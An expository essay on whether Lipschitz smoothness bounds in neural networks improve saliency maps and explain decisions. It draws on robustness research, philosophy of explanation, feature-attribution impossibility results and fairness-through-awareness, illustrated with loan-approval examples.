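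Suppose every training case has x₂ = 0, and a network computes 3x₁ + 4x₂. The gradient is (3, 4), and 64% of its squared length comes from x₂, which never varies in the data. Reducing the second weight to zero changes no prediction on the data, but reducing the first does. A penalty on the gradient's length therefore removes the second weight first, leaving a gradient of (3, 0), which points along the data.

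Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for very small random noise, the share of a network's response that comes from off-surface changes equals the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the surface. A network that responds mainly to natural changes must therefore have a gradient that looks like a natural change. They tested on CIFAR-10 whether robust training produces such networks, which they had not proved.

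They trained ResNet18 networks with gradient penalties, noise-based smoothing and adversarial training, each at several strengths. They used a separate network to estimate the surface of natural images. To measure clarity, they compared each gradient with that of a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to make noisy pictures more realistic.

Without robust training, the networks were more sensitive to off-surface changes than to natural ones. As training became stronger, off-surface sensitivity fell while sensitivity to natural changes stayed about the same, and the gradients became more like the diffusion model's. With still stronger training, sensitivity to natural changes fell too, accuracy dropped sharply, and the gradients became less clear again. The pattern was similar for every type of training.

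If Lipschitz-constrained networks behave the same way, a tighter bound will improve the maps only up to a point. Beyond that point, having to keep large margins will make the network less accurate and its maps less clear.

The clearest gradients may leave out information about the class as well as unnatural noise. Srinivas and colleagues proved that the best possible classifier has a gradient of zero in the parts of an image that carry no information about the class, such as a background that is equally common for cats and dogs. But in a dataset with many varied classes, every part of the image may carry some information, and the best possible classifier's gradient might then highlight almost everything.

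### Separating the constraint, the loss and the architecture

These results make robustness a plausible common cause, but they don't rule out an additional effect of the bound. Testing for one requires a series of networks that differ in one respect at a time:

| Network | Loss | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and batch normalisation, no Lipschitz limit | cross-entropy | – |
| GroupSort, no Lipschitz limit | cross-entropy | architecture |
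| GroupSort, Lipschitz constant of at most 1 | cross-entropy | constraint |
| GroupSort, Lipschitz constant of at most 1 | hKR | loss |

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, rewards a high probability for the correct class. The series can't include an hKR network that has no Lipschitz bound, because such a network could lower its loss indefinitely by scaling up its scores.

In their main experiments, Serrurier and colleagues compared only the two ends of this series, so we can't tell from their results which change mattered. They point out that the 1-Lipschitz networks of Fel and colleagues, which also had more consistent maps, were not optimal transport networks. The hKR loss is therefore probably not essential, but the networks in that comparison also differed in depth, so the effect of the constraint can't be separated from that of the architecture.

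There is some evidence that robustness isn't the whole explanation. In Serrurier and colleagues' comparison with people's choices, the optimal transport networks far outscored an adversarially trained ResNet50. But adversarial training had lowered the ResNet50's accuracy by only about one percentage point, so it may have been too mild to change the gradients much. A fairer comparison would use maps from networks with a similar typical distance to the decision boundary.

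### What a clear map proves

A saliency map can look right and have almost nothing to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines without using a trained model, and found them strikingly similar. Etmann and colleagues' alignment score can't rule out this problem, because a "map" that simply copied the image would get the highest possible score.

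Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer, and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a new network on shuffled labels, so it has to memorize the training images without learning what the classes look like. If a method's maps stay the same in either case, they can't explain what the original network learned.

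Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, which makes the maps sharper. Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradient by the image, so the outline of a bird remained visible after several groups of layers were randomized, but the signs of the pixel scores no longer matched the original ones.

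In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that some of these failures come from the choice of images. If a picture contains a single object, the saliency maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. They built tasks with known answers, such as pairs of photographs in which only one determines the label. In a picture of an espresso next to a baboon, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. Both methods passed, so the checks gave no reason to prefer either.

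Researchers still use the checks with this limitation in mind. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats weight randomization as one diagnostic among several, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but insufficient. The checks also can't show whether smooth networks have better maps, because they test an explanation method on one network at a time, and the plain gradient passes them anyway.

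In one sense, the plain gradient is equally faithful for every network, since it is exactly the slope of the network's output at the given image. A clearer map can be more faithful only to the effect of larger changes, such as hiding part of the image. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) define faithfulness more broadly, as how well an explanation captures the model's decision process. They also warn that papers use terms such as "fidelity" and "robustness" inconsistently. Scores with the same name may therefore measure different things.

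Serrurier and colleagues found that their networks' saliency maps looked better and also scored higher for faithfulness to larger changes. When the team replaced pixels with zeros on ImageNet, the correlation between a saliency map and the drop in the network's output was 0.147 for their network, compared with 0.049 for the unconstrained one. This is evidence that the gradient had become a better guide to larger changes.

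Some of the gain may come from the networks being closer to linear. In a linear model, setting a pixel to zero lowers the output by exactly the slope times the pixel's value, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives each pixel's effect exactly. This method's score rose from 0.079 for the unconstrained network to 0.479 for the optimal transport network on FashionMNIST, and from 0.093 to 0.439 on CelebA. It beat the saliency map on both datasets. But it reached only 0.020 on ImageNet, so near-linearity can't explain the improvement there.

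Srinivas and Fleuret's experiment with borrowed maps suggests a control in which the optimal transport network's maps determine which pixels to hide from the unconstrained network. If those maps also predicted the unconstrained network's output better than its own maps did, part of their advantage would come from locating the object rather than from describing a particular network.

A map that highlights the wrong part of a picture may still be faithful to the network. When the ordinary network's map highlighted the meaningless block in the BlockMNIST test, the network may have been sensitive to small changes there. Ross and Doshi-Velez warn that smoothing the gradient after training can hide such a weakness. Robust training can instead remove it, and the cleaner map then accurately describes a different network.

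## Whether a smoothness bound is an explanation of a decision

The last of the five claims is that the bound can explain a decision. A lender could tell an applicant, "Your score was 1, and we would have approved anyone within a distance of 1 from you." The lender can prove this statement, whereas most explanations of neural networks can't be proved. It is less clear that the statement explains why the model approved the applicant.

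### An argument on each side

The argument in favour runs as follows:

1. To understand a model is to be able to anticipate its outputs.
2. A Lipschitz bound, together with some known outputs, lets a person anticipate other outputs.
3. So a Lipschitz bound gives a person some understanding of the model.

The argument against has a similar form:

1. To explain a decision is to identify what made the difference to it.
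2. A Lipschitz bound identifies no feature of the input and no reason.
3. So a Lipschitz bound explains no decision.

The two conclusions are compatible because one is about understanding a model and the other is about explaining a single decision. Under the argument in favour, a bound helps people understand a model only as far as it helps them predict its outputs, which is very little when the inputs are far from known cases or the bound is loose.

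### Two lenders with the same bound

Suppose a lender's model uses income x₁ and age x₂, both measured in standard deviations from the average, and the lender approves anyone who scores above 0. The model could be f(x) = x₁, which ignores age, or f(x) = x₂, which ignores income. Both have a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 in the 2-norm, so a bound of 1 is tight for both. A third model that gives everyone a score of 1 also satisfies this bound, although its constant is 0.

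An applicant has an income of 1 and an age of 1.

| Model | Score | Certified radius from a bound of 1 | Decision if income were 2 lower | Decision if age were 2 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 1 | 1 | refused | approved |
| Age only | 1 | 1 | approved | refused |
| Same score for everyone | 1 | 1 | approved | approved |

Nobody can tell the income model from the age model using only the bound and this applicant's score. But someone who expects to lose their job needs to know whether the lender uses the income model, and a regulator looking for age discrimination needs to know whether it uses the age model.

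A model that approves every applicant is as smooth as a function can be, and anyone can predict it perfectly. If understanding a model means being able to predict its outputs, people understand this one completely. That seems right, since there is nothing more to learn about how it behaves. But its approvals don't depend on anything about the applicant, so a person can understand a model fully without having a reason, based on the applicant, for any of its decisions.

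### Whether the decision was to be expected

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) gives the account of explanation that most favours the bound. In one of its examples, a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, and the mercury drops before it rises because the glass warms and expands first. The explanation consists of particular facts about the thermometer and general laws about how glass and mercury expand, from which the event follows logically.

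In a deductive-nomological explanation, the event must follow logically from the explanation, which must be true, testable and contain general laws that the derivation needs. Hempel writes in *Two Models of Scientific Explanation* that such an argument shows the event "was to be expected".

A Lipschitz bound can meet these conditions. Suppose Ann scored 1, Carl's features are 0.4 away from hers, and the model's Lipschitz constant is 1. Carl's score must then be at least 0.6, so the lender will approve him. The bound serves as the general law, and Ann's score and the distance are the particular facts. A bound estimated only from sampled slopes may be false, in which case the explanation fails.

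Hempel and Oppenheim argue that a resemblance explains something "only if it involves at least tacit reference to general laws". Carl's similarity to Ann is a reason to expect the same decision only if the model treats similar people similarly, which the bound guarantees within a stated distance.

The bound does not explain Ann's own approval, though her certified radius gives information about people like her. Hempel and Oppenheim require an explanation's general laws to be needed to derive what it explains, but Ann's approval follows without the bound because her score is 1 and the cutoff is 0.

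Even for Carl, the derivation resembles a well-known counterexample to this account of explanation. A falling barometer lets people predict a storm but doesn't explain it, because low air pressure produces both. Similarly, the model produced both Ann's score and Carl's, rather than one score producing the other. The derivation is also identical whether the model used income or age.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* uses a bird guidebook to illustrate the difference between describing and explaining. The guidebook may describe a species' appearance accurately, but it explains nothing that biologists want to know about the species. Similarly, a Lipschitz constant accurately describes a model's behaviour but doesn't explain it.

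### What would have changed the decision

The philosopher James Woodward (1997) argues for a stronger requirement, that an explanation must show both that the outcome was to be expected and how it would have changed under different conditions. Woodward (2000) adds that people could in principle use the relationship between conditions and outcome to manipulate and control the outcome. This suits the lending case, because a refused applicant usually wants to know what to change.

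The certified radius covers only changes too small to reverse the decision, so it can't identify a change that would. It is the same for all three lending models, even though they respond differently to a lower income or age.

The bound does better on a related condition from Hitchcock and Woodward, who say that an explanatory generalization need not be a law of nature but must continue to hold when someone intervenes. A correlation between reported income and repayment may disappear once applicants learn to inflate the incomes they report. A proven global bound on the model holds for every possible input, including inflated incomes, but it has little content.

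Some designs described earlier provide explanatory information that a smoothness bound alone does not. A monotonic network guarantees the direction of a feature's effect, and the gradient of an ideal optimal transport network gives the shortest change to the input that would reverse the decision.

Lewis's account in *Causal Explanation* is less demanding than Woodward's. For Lewis, to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, and information that doesn't name a cause can be enough. If a refused applicant blames a small error in their recorded income, the certified radius may rule that cause out, which on this account would be a small part of an explanation.

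Lewis also distinguishes plain questions, such as "Why did the lender refuse Ben?", from contrastive ones, such as "Why did the lender refuse Ben when it approved Ann?" In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the philosopher Peter Lipton proposed that the answer to a contrastive question should cite a cause of one outcome that has no counterpart in the causal history of the other.

For contrastive questions, such as why Ann scored higher than Ben, the bound can sometimes identify features that contributed to the difference. Suppose the Lipschitz constant is 1, Ann scores 1.0 and Ben scores −0.5. Ben's income is 1.4 lower than Ann's and his age is 0.6 lower. Changing Ann's age to Ben's can lower her score by at most 0.6, so the difference in income must account for at least 0.9 of the 1.5 gap. Changing her income to his can lower her score by at most 1.4, so the difference in age must account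 for at least 0.1. These minimums hold whichever feature one changes first.

The two scores and the bound therefore prove that both features mattered and that income mattered more. So a bound can sometimes identify a feature, contrary to the argument against it. But the proof works only because the gap of 1.5 is close to 1.52, the largest gap the constant allows over the distance between Ann and Ben. With a bound of 3, either feature alone could account for the whole gap.

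### What the bound leaves out about the inside of the model

Computer scientists often use "interpretability" in other senses. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton argues that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense. Besides simulatability, Lipton describes decomposability, where every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning, and algorithmic transparency, where people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, say, that it reaches a unique solution. A Lipschitz bound provides neither, because the entries of an orthogonal matrix are as hard to read as those of any other weight matrix, and two training runs can still produce different networks.

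The bound fits better with what Lipton calls post-hoc interpretation, which gives useful information about a trained model without showing how it works. One form is explanation by example, as when doctors cite case studies to support a treatment. A bound adds a limit on how different two cases can be before the comparison is no longer safe.

Lipton also suggests that explanations of automated decisions should rest on falsifiable statements and give people a way to contest them. A certified radius doesn't help an applicant contest the use of age, because the applicant can't tell from the radius that the model used age.

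An example that Lipton takes from Caruana and colleagues (2015) shows how serious such an omission can be. A model for predicting deaths from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern was real, but it arose because these patients received more aggressive treatment. If hospitals had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have received less care. A doctor who could read the model's weight on asthma would notice the problem, but not from a Lipschitz constant of 1 alone, which allows a weight of −0.5 as well as +0.5.

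Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave identically while relying on very different internal mechanisms. Two networks that compute the same function have the same Lipschitz constant, even if they compute it in different ways.

Lee and colleagues argue that claims about how a model works should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A proven Lipschitz bound is all three, because a single pair of inputs could refute it, anyone can recompute it, and it limits outputs nobody has seen yet. So a claim can meet these standards without describing a mechanism.

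Claims about a model's mechanisms often fail when tested. Lee and colleagues imagine a neuron that makes a translation program choose the masculine form in Spanish. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron may be responding to the profession or to the gender, and we can't tell which from the training data. A smoothness bound is more reliable than such interpretations, but it only limits how much the model's output can change when its input changes.

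Bounds on individual layers can help researchers decide which parts of a network to study, but they still have to work out what those parts compute. Suppose all the layers after a certain point have a combined Lipschitz constant of at most 1. If a component always adds a vector of length at most 0.01 to the network's internal values at that point, deleting it changes the output by at most 0.01 on any input. Researchers can then ignore the component, knowing the largest error this could cause. In an unconstrained network, later layers might amplify the same contribution enormously.

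### Whether smoothness makes attributions trustworthy

A bound might still contribute to an explanation by making attributions more reliable. This would be valuable because some popular attributions can be no better than random guessing as a guide to how a model behaves, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024).

The result covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and model classes as rich as neural networks. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as the average output. It is linear if the attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. The result is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions usually mislead people.

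If a model's only feature is income, the SHAP value for an applicant is the model's output for that applicant minus the average output. This shows how the applicant's score compares with the average, but not whether the score rises or falls with income near the applicant's income.

Suppose incomes are evenly spread between −1 and 1, and consider two models:

f(x) = 0.6x − 0.4|x|

g(x) = −0.6x − 0.4|x|

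Both models, f and g, give a score of 0 to an applicant with an income of 0, and both have an average score of −0.2. Income therefore has a SHAP value of 0.2 in each case. But f rises with income everywhere and g falls everywhere, so earning more would raise the applicant's score under f and lower it under g. Both models have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the constant doesn't show which way the score would move either.

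Bilodeau and colleagues remark that assuming Lipschitz structure does not avoid their result. This is true if the constant can be as large as the construction requires. Their constructions use piecewise linear functions, each with some finite Lipschitz constant. Assuming a fixed, known constant is stronger and can rule out some of the misleading models.

If an applicant has an income of 1, the highest in the range, and the model has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the SHAP value can't exceed 1. If the score at an income of 1 were no higher than at 0.9, the SHAP value could be at most about 0.90, because the score can't fall fast enough over the remaining incomes to bring the average down further. A SHAP value of 0.95 therefore proves that the score is higher at 1 than at 0.9. If the Lipschitz constant were known only to be at most 2, the 0.90 limit would rise to about 1.81, and a SHAP value of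 0.95 would no longer prove this. As with Ann and Ben, the bound is informative only when the model comes close to reaching it.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. A Lipschitz bound complements this approach by limiting how much the score can change between tested inputs. If the constant is 1, the model is tested at incomes 0.2 apart, and every score is at least 0.1 above the cutoff, then no score in between can fall below the cutoff. With many features, however, covering the input space this way would take far too many tests.

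Smoothness also doesn't help when features work only in combination. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. Suppose a model's score is the smaller of two features, each between 0 and 1, and hiding a feature sets it to 0. The score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but when both features are 1, hiding either one or both lowers the score from 1 to 0.

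An attribution that gives the features scores a and b predicts drops of a, b and a + b. The three errors add up to at least 1 whatever a and b are, since

|1 − a| + |1 − b| + |a + b − 1| ≥ 1

*Sum-of-Parts* instead assigns scores to groups of features. A score of 1 for the pair, which the model loses if either feature is missing, describes this function exactly.

A further problem is that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, as *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves. Suppose income and age are always equal in a lender's training data. A model that uses only income and a model that uses only age then fit the data equally well, and chance may determine which one training produces. A faithful ranking puts income first for one and age first for the other, so it can change between training runs. It can avoid this only by leaving the two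 features unranked.

Limiting the Lipschitz constant to 1 doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it permits both models. But if training also rewards large margins, it favours a third model, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which also has a constant of 1 in the 2-norm but gives the applicant with an income and age of 1 a score of 1.41 instead of 1. Every training run that finds the best such linear model would then use both features equally. The ranking is stable because it is a tie, which is consistent with the theorem. This benefit depends on how distance is measured, because in the maximum norm the income model, the age model and every weighted average of them do equally well.

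### Stating how far an explanation holds

A bound could instead accompany an explanation and show where that explanation applies. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want explanations that also hold for nearby inputs, and the Lipschitz constant is a natural candidate for determining how near those inputs must be.

A Lipschitz constant alone can't confirm an explanation that uses slopes. Suppose an explanation gives a slope of 0.5 for the score per unit of income. If income increases by 0.2, the predicted rise in the score is 0.1. But if the model's Lipschitz constant is 1, the actual change could be anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Smaller steps shrink the prediction and the range in the same proportion, so the constant doesn't guarantee even the direction of the change, however small the step.

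A limit on curvature predicts changes in the score more precisely than the Lipschitz constant alone. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most H, a prediction based on the exact slope is wrong by at most H · t²/2 at distance t. With H = 0.5, the error at a distance of 0.2 is at most 0.01, so a predicted rise of 0.1 means the score rises by between 0.09 and 0.11. The Lipschitz constant alone gives only the distances described earlier, within which a decision or a ranking of SHAP values holds.

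A lender that published these distances could also compare them across groups of applicants. Subhash and colleagues use "homogeneity" for whether explanations are equally good for different groups. If the typical certified radius were 0.5 for one group and 0.1 for another, applicants in the second group could learn much less from decisions about similar applicants.

### Limiting the design, as sparsity does

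Developers often make models easier to understand by restricting them in advance. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* includes decision trees optimized to be as small as possible and a method that searches for short formulas. This kind of sparsity reduces how much a person has to read. A Lipschitz limit also restricts a model's design, but it does so by reducing how much the parts a person hasn't read can change the output.

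A small Lipschitz constant is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to be easy to understand. The function 1000x is easy to understand because it has only one feature, but its Lipschitz constant is 1,000. A linear model that gives each of 10,000 features a weight of 0.01 has a constant of 1 in the 2-norm, but nobody could keep track of all its weights.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, shows how smoothness and a small number of features work together. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model, and measures its complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. For a model with d features between 0 and 1, divide each feature's range into m equal parts and record the model's output at the centre of every resulting cell. The table is accurate to within δ everywhere if

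m ≥ L · √d / (2δ)

With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, a model with two features needs 8 parts per feature, which gives a table of 64 cells that a person could read. A model with ten features needs 16 parts per feature, or about a trillion cells.

This is an upper limit on the size of the explanation. A linear model with ten features, for example, needs only ten weights and a constant. Rao also states a lower limit for every Lipschitz function, with the same exponential dependence on the number of features. That limit can't hold as stated, because a single number describes a constant function exactly. Smoothness guarantees a short explanation only when there are few features.

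### Treating like cases alike

A bound can also help justify a decision. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Dwork and colleagues proposed that a fair system should treat similar people similarly, and expressed this as a Lipschitz condition. Two people's chances of any outcome may differ by no more than the distance between them. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

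Dwork and colleagues apply the Lipschitz condition to the probability of each decision because a fixed cutoff would violate it. With a cutoff of 0, the lender approves an applicant who scores 0.001 and refuses one who scores −0.001, however smooth the score is. A small Lipschitz constant for a score therefore doesn't ensure that similar applicants get the same decision. To meet the condition, the lender would have to decide borderline cases by lottery, which some applicants might find harder to accept than a cutoff.

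If a lender's model meets the Lipschitz condition, the lender can answer some complaints by proving that it did not treat the applicant very differently from similar people. But a model that approves everyone also meets the condition perfectly, even if it lends to people who can't repay.

The condition also depends on what counts as similar. Suppose the chance of approval rises smoothly with income under one system and with age under another. If distance includes both features, both systems can meet the condition. If distance counts only income, two applicants with the same income are at distance 0 and must have the same chance of approval, so the age system fails. If distance counts only age, the income system fails.

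The moral judgement that age should not matter is therefore part of choosing the distance, and calculating a Lipschitz constant cannot supply it. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that finding a suitable distance is one of the hardest parts of their proposal, and suggest that a regulator or civil rights organization might provide one.

Once people have chosen a distance, however, they can use a bound to answer a question about the reasons for a decision. If a model has a finite Lipschitz constant under a distance that ignores age, changing an applicant's age alone can't change the score. The lender can then prove to a refused applicant that the model didn't use their age directly, although it may still have used features correlated with age.
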